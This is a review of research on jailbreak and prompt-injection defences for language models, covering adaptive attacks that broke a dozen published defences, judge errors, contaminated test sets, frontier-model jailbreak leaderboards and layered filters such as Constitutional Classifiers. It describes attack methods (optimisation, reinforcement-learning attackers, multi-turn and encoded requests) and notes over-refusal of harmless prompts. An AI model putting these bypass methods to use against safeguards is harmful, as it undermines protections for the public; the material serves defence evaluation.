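A static test can make almost any model look safe. Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries*, built 21 scenarios in which an attacking model reads the target's replies and changes its approach between rounds. When they counted only the attacker's first message, the success rate was between 0% and 1%.

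### Twelve defences under stronger attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) is the broadest demonstration. It tested new attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The team included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, companies that depend on such defences themselves.

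Three of the defences add text to the model's input. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from outside text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model still follows it. Static injections succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defences, but adaptive injections succeeded about 95% of the time or more. RPO, which is meant to stop jailbreaks, adds a protective prompt found by an optimisation program. An adaptive attack got past it on 98% of requests.

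Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign instead train the model on examples of attacks. Adaptive attacks beat Circuit Breakers on every request and StruQ in every case. Static attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign on AgentDojo, but an adaptive attack raised it to 96%. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), Schwinn and Geisler had already achieved a 100% success rate against both released Circuit Breakers models by making only three changes to an attack from the original evaluation.

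Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters that screen text for attacks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, adaptive injections succeeded at least 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Many of the successful injections looked like routine workplace messages, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block harmless messages. PIGuard already had this problem, and the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it in place, compared with 74% without it.

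The last two defences rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel gives a separate model a secret test task along with the outside text, and treats the text as hostile if the model fails the task. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, they probably came from an injection. Attackers got past Data Sentinel and made models perform a task the attackers chose with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. Against MELON on a Llama model, attackers who knew nothing about the defence succeeded 76% of the time, and those who knew how it worked succeeded 95% of the time.

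The table shows, for two of the models, the share of AgentDojo scenarios in which the injection worked. The static attack used a single template, while the adaptive attack could make up to 800 queries per scenario.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: static | Gemini 2.5 Pro: adaptive | GPT-5 Mini: static | GPT-5 Mini: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
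| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so any new defence tested on this model with this attack would have got a perfect result, whether or not it had any effect.

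Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences add no robustness. That fits the Gemini results, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 75% to 47%, a real but far from sufficient improvement. The researchers believe a larger budget would also have produced high success rates on GPT-5 Mini, though they did not test this. Both models are now well behind the frontier, so the figures are better evidence about testing methods than about today's products.

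### What the attackers had that the original testers lacked

The defences' developers had mostly tested them against fixed sets of known attacks, or against general-purpose attack programs that had small budgets and weren't adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues chose the kind of attack that seemed most likely to work on each defence. One kind produced optimised strings like those described earlier. Another trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when it got closer to success. A third used a language model to revise a pool of promising attacks over many rounds. For the filters, the attacker also saw the filter's confidence score after each attempt.

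The comparison between static and adaptive attacks has a flaw of the sort Chouldechova and colleagues describe. It sets one attempt with a template against as many as 800 queries, so some of the gap comes from persistence and not from adapting to the defence. The study did not repeat the static attack hundreds of times, so that share is unknown. The distinction hardly matters to a company deciding whether to rely on a defence, though, since real attackers can also try again.

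The fourth kind of attacker was human. More than 500 people entered a competition with $20,000 in prizes, and between them they beat all 40 challenges. The participants and the automated search both faced 29 scenarios. The participants collectively succeeded in all 29, and the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people could try each scenario while the search ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29, one succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

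Most individual submissions still failed. In one scenario with a reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and only 0.4% with MELON. MELON worked very well by that measure, but it still failed to keep every attacker out. In other scenarios, a higher share of submissions succeeded with a defence than without one. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate was 23.8% with PromptGuard and 9.3% without a defence. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. The competition rewarded the shortest successful attack, so people who had found one kept submitting shorter versions, which could easily have distorted the rate.

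### The precedent in image recognition

Researchers had found the same problem in image recognition years earlier. Many defences against adversarial examples (images altered so that a model misidentifies what they show) looked strong in their developers' tests but failed soon after publication.

By 2020 most researchers in the field accepted that they had to test defences adaptively. Yet Tramer, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented 13 defences from leading conferences whose developers had attempted adaptive tests. No single strategy would have been enough for all 13, so a developer can run an adaptive test in good faith and still miss the attack that works.

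One approach did bring lasting gains for image models. The developer generates new attacks against the model throughout its training, instead of collecting a set in advance, which makes the model more robust to the kinds of attack used. This is harder for language models. An attack on an image usually has to stay within a small, measurable distance of the original, and a program can search that space efficiently. A jailbreak can be any text, and programs that search for one are slow and unreliable. Nasr and colleagues consider the testing of language-model defences worse than the testing of image defences was a decade earlier.

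Adaptive attacks had also beaten language-model defences earlier in 2025, when Zhan, Fang and colleagues bypassed all eight defences they tested, with success rates consistently above 50% (*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*).

### When the judge is wrong

Few studies have people read every answer. An automated judge usually decides, and it can flag a harmless answer or miss a harmful one. If *a* is the true success rate, *t* the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and *f* the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, the measured rate will on average be

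*t* · *a* + *f* · (1 − *a*)

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with human verdicts on 596 answers. The widely used HarmBench classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, but Gao's figures imply that it also flagged about 16% of the harmless ones. With those error rates, if an attack succeeded 2% of the time, its measured success rate would be about 18%.

Gao suggests correcting for this by multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are actually harmful. For this classifier, it was 83.5%. But precision depends on how common harmful answers are, and nearly half the answers in Gao's sample were harmful. At a true rate of 2%, only about one flagged answer in nine would be harmful, so multiplying by 83.5% would leave most of the error.

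The other three judges were small general-purpose models that Gao instructed to grade the answers. They caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful ones, so they would make almost any defence look good. Larger models with better instructions might do much better.

Comparisons between models are also less reliable, because a judge may make different mistakes on each. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that an attack beats exactly half the time. A judge that correctly labels 80% of the answers from each could still report attack success rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other.

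Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, first used a judge that searched answers for standard refusal phrases. It gave attack success rates of 16.8% for Llama 3 8B and 40.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. When a language model judged the content of the answers instead, the rates were 17.2% and 18.4%. Much of the apparent gap between the models arose because the first judge's phrase list contained only straight apostrophes, so it counted 49 of Llama 3.1's refusals, which used curly ones, as successful jailbreaks.

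The definition of success mattered even more. Across all seven models, the second judge rated 29.1% of answers as at least partly harmful, but only 2.6% as fully harmful. Nobody has yet properly checked that judge's ratings against human ones.

Attacks that try many times can also look more successful than they are, because each extra answer gives the judge another chance to flag a harmless answer as harmful. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people reviewed 6,642 answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful and rated only 1,437 of them harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate, which generates many variations of a request, fell to last place after a correction for false alarms.

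In the same paper, four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced sample of these answers. Judges probably do better in ordinary use, because every answer in the sample had already been flagged once, which excluded the plain refusals that any judge would recognise. The result is more worrying for panels of judges, because the judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. A panel like the one Franco used to score HackAgent's attacks reduces the errors of individual judges but can't correct a mistake they all share.

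Judge error is an unlikely explanation for the results in *The Attacker Moves Second*. AgentDojo checks whether the agent took the harmful action, and the researchers also verified the successful attacks by hand. They did find that their attacking model got high scores against StruQ by repeating the target phrase many times, which made the defended model likely to echo it but proved nothing about the defence.

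### Test sets that models may have seen

Public test sets make results easier to compare, but developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident. A model can then score well because it has memorised the test.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared filters on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. Nemotron-Safety-8B's accuracy fell from 64.8% to 24.1%. Memorisation is one possible cause, but the new prompts were also harder. They hid their purpose in a plausible context, while the public ones tended to be openly harmful.

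*GuardNet* (2026) reports F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of attacks caught, for a detector from Protect AI. The detector had a perfect score on a test set that overlapped with public data and a score of zero on JailbreakBench, which it had not seen. The zero may exaggerate the effect of memorisation, because the detector is designed to find prompt injections and the JailbreakBench set consists largely of plain requests. The guardrail study, however, had counted JailbreakBench among its public sources. Whether a test set is new to a detector depends on when the developer collected the training data, which outsiders often don't know.

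Published attacks become less effective in the same way. The template that never worked on GPT-5 Mini had been public since 2024, and OpenAI may have trained the model on it or on something similar. An adaptive attacker largely avoids this problem by writing new attacks for each test.

### Whether an unlimited attacker is a fair standard

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with ample computing power and tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. This follows a security convention dating back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a 19th-century cryptographer who held that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Encryption meets this standard because breaking it would take more computation than anyone has, but a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of processors does not.

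An adaptive attack is a severe test for a commercial product. Real services don't show attackers a filter's confidence score, and they can suspend accounts that keep triggering the filter. A defence that makes an attack 50 times more expensive may be well worth having, which is why some rankings of models now measure the attacker's cost. Nasr and colleagues partly accept this argument, calling filters limited but useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

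Even so, the attacks in their study needed far less than unlimited resources. In the scenarios where the search succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and the defence. Attackers may not need much feedback either. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025) reported that participants had developed successful attacks without seeing the model's answers. The grand prize winner objected that a real attacker would have seen them, by testing on their own account first. AI agents can now find new attacks themselves, which makes adaptive testing easier. The attacks they found in *Claudini* (2026) outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

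Researchers who build defences have largely accepted the criticism. *Revisiting JBShield*, which breaks one defence and proposes a replacement, describes adaptive testing as a prerequisite for credible safety claims and applies it to the replacement. Others have moved protection out of the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an adaptive attacker to try to extract secrets from nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held used ordinary application code to check the finished answer, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This kind of check is harder to apply to harmful advice, which can take endless forms, than to a secret the application already knows and can search for.

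The failure of the 12 defences is no evidence against designs such as CaMeL. Nasr and colleagues left these designs out of their tests because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, where the agent fixes its plan before it reads the injected instructions. The researchers recommend testing such designs on tasks that the agent can't plan fully in advance.

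## Which frontier models are hardest to jailbreak?

In public tests from 2026, Claude and GPT models have usually been the hardest to jailbreak and Grok models among the easiest. This ranking is approximate because testers use different attacks, requests and definitions of success, and because developers release new models so often that most published results describe older versions.

### FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks

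The *AI Security Leaderboard* is the most useful comparison because FAR.AI ran the same attacks on every model and looked for universal jailbreaks, which an attacker can reuse. In June and July 2026, FAR.AI tested flagship models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the maker of Grok.

The test used 67 building blocks for attacks, such as role-play, false authority and encodings, taken mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. These combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. A program drew 1,000 of them at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand. The test was static, meaning that none of the attacks changed in response to the target's replies.

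The harmful requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. To save money, FAR.AI tested the attacks in stages. An attack first had to work on at least four of eight requests in an area, then on half of 24 new ones, and finally on 75% of the full set of 72. The table shows how many attacks passed all three stages in at least one area.

| Model | Random search (1,000 attacks) | Expert's attacks (500) | Average cost of finding one at random |
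|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if any exist |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if any exist |

Expertise made a large difference. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the red-teamer's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones, even though the red-teamer had not tailored the attacks to any model. The two sets of attacks tended to do best against the same models in the same areas (a rank correlation of 0.93), so experience seems to have helped the red-teamer exploit the same weaknesses more efficiently rather than find new ones.

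A newer model was not always safer. In four of the five areas, the red-teamer found about as many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3, or more. In biology, the red-teamer found ten for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5.

### What the dollar figures mean

The costs for Grok and Gemini are simple averages: the amount FAR.AI spent on random attacks, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. FAR.AI also estimated the cost for an attacker who needs only one and stops there. Leaving out a correction for near-identical attacks, the estimate is

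cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per attack × attacks tried before one works

A careful attacker would test each attack on 8 requests and continue to the full set of 103 only if at least half of those 8 succeeded. If a share *s* of attacks passes this first check, each attack takes 8 + 95*s* attempts on average, or about 13 when 5% pass. A universal jailbreak for chemical weapons would then cost $102 on Grok 4.5 and $307 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without the first check, it would cost $719 on Grok. These estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

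The figure for Claude and GPT is only a lower bound, and it depends on how much testing FAR.AI did. If none of *n* randomly chosen attacks works, the share *p* that would work is, with 95% confidence, below the value at which

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

which is roughly 3/*n*. After 1,000 failures, up to 0.3% of all the possible attacks could still be universal jailbreaks. Out of 100 million, that would be 300,000. The identical bounds for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also don't mean that the two are equally secure, since neither model failed and there was nothing to compare.

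An attack on Grok 4.5 that worked reliably in at least one area cost $58 on average. FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), exaggerates this by describing $58 as enough for an attack that worked in every area tested, but neither search found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

The biology result may overstate how well the models resist jailbreaks. FAR.AI compared its automated judge's verdicts with human verdicts on 600 answers. The judge rarely flagged a harmless answer, but it missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks overall and 33% of those in biology. At that miss rate, a biology jailbreak that worked on every request would have a measured success rate of about 67%, too low to count as universal. The miss rate must vary between attacks, because ten attacks did count as universal in biology against Grok 4.3.

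FAR.AI argues that these errors don't change the ranking, because the judge's error rates were similar across models. But the human check included no successful jailbreaks of Claude or GPT models, so the judge's miss rate on those models is unknown. Even so, judge error is unlikely to explain the gap between zero and hundreds.

### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI used the same collection of attacks to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A developer meets it by having reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily found attack of these kinds reliably gets practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly did not meet the standard in July 2026.

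The standard relies on defences that other developers have already published and deployed. FAR.AI recommends combining several of them, including filters on requests and answers, monitoring of the model's reasoning and internal signals, and training that keeps users from overriding the developer's instructions. The announcement suggests that governments could require the AI services they buy to meet the standard.

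Meeting the standard is weaker evidence about a model's resistance to jailbreaks than failing it, because FAR.AI deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies. Searching for them separately on every model would have cost too much. FAR.AI acknowledges that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have therefore passed only a broad static test, and static tests have often made a defence look much stronger than it was.

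DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, did far worse in an earlier FAR.AI test. According to *Security Stress Test* (2026), low-skilled attackers got past its built-in safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested. A public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model worked on V4-Pro without changes.

### Results for newer models

FAR.AI's July results do not cover Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4, but Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers some of these newer models. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private to keep them out of training data, and reports the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons, that chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the figures were 2.9%, 3.3% and 6.2%.

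OpenAI's models still seem harder to jailbreak than Google's, although even a 1.4% attack success rate gives little protection against someone who can try hundreds of times.

Gray Swan also held a public competition in November 2026, in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. About 2.8% of the messages succeeded, and only 1,179 participants had any success. GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, with 11.4%. If GPT-6.1 Terra received an average share of the messages, about 650 attacks on it still succeeded.

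Some of the best evidence on Claude is slightly older. F5's *AI Insights August 2026* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first for security and Grok 4.5 last. F5 sells security products, but its ranking matches FAR.AI's at the top and bottom. The top scores in F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) were very close: 98.01 for Fable 5, 97.40 for the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and 94.68 for Claude Opus 5. None of this is good evidence about Fable 5.2, especially since Franco found Fable 5.1 easier to jailbreak than Fable 5.

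A model can also do well on such tests by refusing too much. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that tries to correct for this. It combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses, which gets more weight, with the share of similar harmless requests it answers. Artificial Analysis points out that if only refusals counted, a model that refused everything would come first.

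A model that refuses most harmless questions on a subject is hard to jailbreak there partly because it is not much use for that subject at all. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, repeatedly tested models from ten developers for its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026). One Anthropic model answered only about 37% of the harmless biology questions until early November, when the figure rose to 57%.

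### How long an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute instead measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. By the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The jailbroken models' answers were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

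But some models had become much harder to jailbreak. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the first, using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the expert had to develop a new attack.

The institute does not name the two systems. It chose them to illustrate progress, so the 40-fold difference is not an industry average. It also notes that progress can look fast or slow depending on the systems and subjects it measures. The time also depends on the attacker. A beginner would probably need far longer than seven hours, while an expert who already knew the new attack could reuse it in minutes.

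In a December 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who works on these tests at the institute, said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. Among the latest models from different developers, he said, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. He called time a rough metric.

Public accounts of how hard a model is to jailbreak conflict partly because resistance varies so much by subject. Developers have concentrated their strongest safeguards on a few areas, above all biological weapons. A company can truthfully report that a new model is very hard to jailbreak in those areas, and users can still post toxic answers from the same model a few hours later.

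More capable models were not much safer. The institute compared models' resistance to attack in Gray Swan's 2025 agent competition with their scores on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, and found that capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance (*R*² = 0.097). The competition's attacks targeted agents, so the figure may not apply exactly to universal jailbreaks in chat.

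Davies attributes the improvement mainly to developers' spending on classifiers and additional training, and FAR.AI reached a similar conclusion about Claude and GPT. A model's capability can even help an attacker, who can get a request past the classifier by writing it in a language or code that the model understands but the classifier does not.

### When the attacker can keep talking

A model's rank can change when the attacker sends more than one message. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models for Cisco, which sells security products. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and also ran 6,986 attacks in conversations where the attacker could adapt to the model's replies.

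Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate on single prompts, at 2.19%, but its rate rose to 11.16% in conversations. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 18.10% to 73.35%. Claude and GPT-5.4 therefore look almost equally secure on single prompts, although attacks in conversations succeeded more than twice as often on GPT-5.4 as on Claude.

Amazon's three Nova models resisted attacks better in conversations than on single prompts, and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest attack success rate in conversations, 7.89%. More turns alone cannot explain this, since an attacker can always stop after the first message. The two tests probably differed in other ways, such as the requests or the attack techniques. Those differences could also explain some of the rise in conversations for Claude, GPT and Gemini.

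A test of Grok 4.1 Fast avoids this problem by changing only whether reasoning was on. Turning it on cut the success rate of jailbreaks in conversations by 44.83 percentage points. This is clearer evidence that reasoning helps than Young's comparison of two separately released Kimi models. It also means a customer who turns reasoning off to save time or money could make the model much easier to jailbreak.

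Conley and Chang tested the models without the system prompts and content filters of a finished product, and they warn that the ranking could change with more attacks or updated models. Their single prompts also covered subjects such as profanity and specialised advice, which many developers restrict less than weapons.

### Text, pictures and plain requests

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in January 2026, including two that generate images. For the five that write text, the table compares safe rates (the share of responses that counted as safe) on standard safety tests and against known jailbreaks.

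| Model | Text: standard tests | Text: jailbreaks | Text and images: jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6% | 54.3% | 97.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.6% | 46.4% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.1% | 41.2% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.2% | 33.4% | 78.9% |
| Doubao 1.8 | 82.1% | 31.4% | 58.7% |

GPT-5.2 scored highest on every measure, but its safe rate still fell to about 54% under text jailbreaks. Ma and colleagues describe Grok 4.1 Fast as last or near last on every measure, but in their own results it was the worst of the five models on standard tests and the second best under text jailbreaks. A model's willingness to answer plain harmful requests is evidently a poor predictor of how well it resists jailbreaks.

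GPT-5.2's 97.2% probably reflects weaker attacks in that test, since adding images is unlikely to have made the model safer. Scores are comparable between models within a column, but not between the text and image columns.

The image generators were less safe than most of the text models even on standard tests. Google's Nano Banana Pro had a safe rate of 60.0% on those tests and 54.0% under attack, while the rate for ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 fell from 47.9% to 19.7%. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two models handle harmful requests. Nano Banana Pro tends to produce a safer picture instead, while Seedream usually either refuses or produces the harmful image, so an attack that avoids the refusal meets little further resistance.

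### Jailbreaks that worked across companies

In April 2025, much the same attack could still work on most of the market. The CERT Coordination Center, a part of Carnegie Mellon University that publishes warnings about software weaknesses, described two such attacks in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). One used a fictional scenario as cover and affected services from eight companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral and X. The other exploited models' willingness to discuss answers they should not give, and affected services from all of these companies except Meta.

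Each attack worked on multiple services with almost identical wording, which suggests that the models shared a weakness. The centre rated the attacks as low in severity on their own but warned that misuse was more likely because they worked on so many services.

The notice includes a reply from only one company, DeepSeek, which called the first attack a traditional jailbreak and not a flaw in the system's architecture, and said it would keep improving its protections. The notice marks DeepSeek as unaffected by that attack, although its main text lists DeepSeek among the affected services. According to the main text, several companies sent statements and changed their services, but the entries for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and X contain no statement.

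The notice gives no success rates, so it's unclear how reliably the attacks worked on each service. By July 2026, the leading models clearly differed in how well they resisted jailbreaks. Hundreds of FAR.AI's attacks worked reliably on Grok 4.5, but none of them did on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The stronger models' resistance gives the public only limited protection, because an attacker whom Claude refuses can switch to Grok.

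### Why the reports disagree

Which model is hardest to jailbreak depends on the test, and the tests use measures too different to combine their results into one score.

| Test | Date | Measure | Hardest to jailbreak | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | December 2025 | Expert time to a universal jailbreak | Not named | 10 minutes to over 7 hours |
| Ma and colleagues, text | January 2026 | Unsafe responses under known jailbreaks | GPT-5.2 | 45.7% to 68.6% |
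| Conley and Chang, single prompts | May 2026 | Success per prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% to 64.9% |
| Conley and Chang, conversations | May 2026 | Success per attack | Nova 2 Lite | 7.9% to 88.3% |
| *AI Security Leaderboard* | July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 to 385 |
| Gray Swan, competition | November 2026 | Success per message | GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.3% to 11.4% |

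Some of the disagreement comes from testing different layers of the same product. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio asked several versions of the model for help evading biosecurity screening. An early version with OpenAI's biological classifiers switched off rarely refused, while the versions with full production safeguards refused every time. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. These were not jailbreak tests, but they show that one model can refuse rarely or every time depending on which layers are active.

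Comparisons of open-weight and closed models have the same difficulty. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, with the safeguards in place, and runs open-weight models without any classifiers. This is realistic, because an attacker can also run an open-weight model without classifiers, but it compares a whole service with a model on its own.

Results also change over time. SecureBio has found that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days, so two careful testers could get different results a month apart. But most of the scores it tracked in October and early November 2026 were stable, so this is a smaller problem than the differences in method.

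Commercial interests may affect how companies present their results. F5 and Cisco sell protection against the weaknesses they report, and Gray Swan is also a security company. All three have a reason to make models look vulnerable, but less reason to favour one developer over another.

The largest source of confusion is the difference between a universal jailbreak and a single success. Suppose that a tester has 100 harmful requests and 100 attacks, and that each attack works on exactly one request, a different one each time. Every request then has an attack that works, so the success rate per request is 100%. But each attack works on only 1% of the requests, so none comes close to being universal. In symbols, let *s*(*a*, *r*) be 1 if attack *a* works on request *r* and 0 if it doesn't. With *R* requests, the two measures are

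share of requests unblocked = (1/*R*) Σᵣ maxₐ *s*(*a*, *r*)

reach of the best single attack = maxₐ (1/*R*) Σᵣ *s*(*a*, *r*)

The first is always at least as large as the second, and in this example it is 100 times as large. So Claude Fable 5 could have no known universal jailbreak in July 2026 and still give Franco 620 harmful completions.

The measures also correspond to different dangers. Someone who wants one harmful answer needs only one successful jailbreak, but a project that depends on many answers, such as developing a weapon, is much easier with a universal jailbreak.

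A shared way of grading jailbreaks would make the reports easier to compare. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, modelled on the scale that security engineers use for software flaws. The framework would grade each jailbreak by how much capability it gives the attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use.

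## Do filters around the model hold where training fails?

Filters around a model stop many jailbreaks that its safety training doesn't. But skilled attackers have beaten some of the strongest filters, in one case after months of work.

Developers combine safety training and classifiers with other imperfect protections, an approach that security engineers call defence in depth. Access checks limit who may use a model. Some services use probes, simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity while it writes. Afterwards, the company can review conversations for signs of misuse and ban accounts.

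### How imperfect layers combine

Suppose that two filters each miss 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get past both, because 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. But filters often fail on the same attacks. If *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses, the share of attacks that gets past both is

*m*₁*m*₂ + ρ √[*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) *m*₂(1 − *m*₂)]

If the two filters' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the share of attacks that get past both rises from 1% to 5.5%. With a correlation of 1, it is 10%, and the second filter adds nothing. An adaptive attacker raises the share further by looking for attacks that every layer misses.

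*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tested a defence on two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The defence marks the user's message as data, adds a safety reminder and has the same model reread its own answer in a separate context. With one fixed attack on each of 300 harmful requests, the defence cut the share that succeeded from 34.0% to 9.7% on Qwen and from 21.7% to 4.0% on Llama.

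With both layers, an attacker with ten attempts per request still succeeded on 45.0% of the requests to Qwen, compared with 74.3% when the model had no defence. The second layer did help, since the rate was 56.7% with only the message marked as data. But both layers rely on the same model's judgement, so they can only catch harm that the model recognises. The defence also made the models refuse more harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, raising the refusal rate on these prompts from 9.6% to 19.6% for Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% for Llama.

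An earlier version of the defence shows how one weak layer can undermine the rest. A classifier screened each request, and only the requests it flagged received further protection. The classifier failed to flag 116 of the 300 harmful requests, and those 116 accounted for 73% of successful attacks. Bayoumi and colleagues then removed the classifier and applied the further protection to every request.

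### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented filters on a commercial model. They take their name from the "constitution" used to train them, a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). The rules allow an explanation of high-school chemistry, for example, but not help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes example requests and answers for each rule. The developers then translate and reword the examples, apply known jailbreaks to some of them, and train the classifiers on the results.

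One classifier checks the request. Another estimates, after every token the model writes, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the service stops the answer. Users therefore don't have to wait for the service to check a finished text.

Anthropic first tested a prototype on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It invited 405 people to find one technique that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for success. According to Anthropic's research summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 of them actively took part over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model gives, or more than six with full detail.

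One report seemed to show a successful jailbreak, but a fault in the software around the classifiers had let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. A service can therefore leak harmful text even when its filter correctly flags it.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so the researchers trained a less restrictive version that needed less computation. Of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. In a sample of 5,000 real user conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. They also increased computation by 23.7%. These jailbreak tests were automated, and the 3,000 hours of human attacks were on the prototype, not the version with the low refusal rate.

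A public challenge in February 2025 gave outsiders a week to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 serious participants, who spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats. The system held for five days. Four participants then got answers to all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a technique that Anthropic considered borderline universal.

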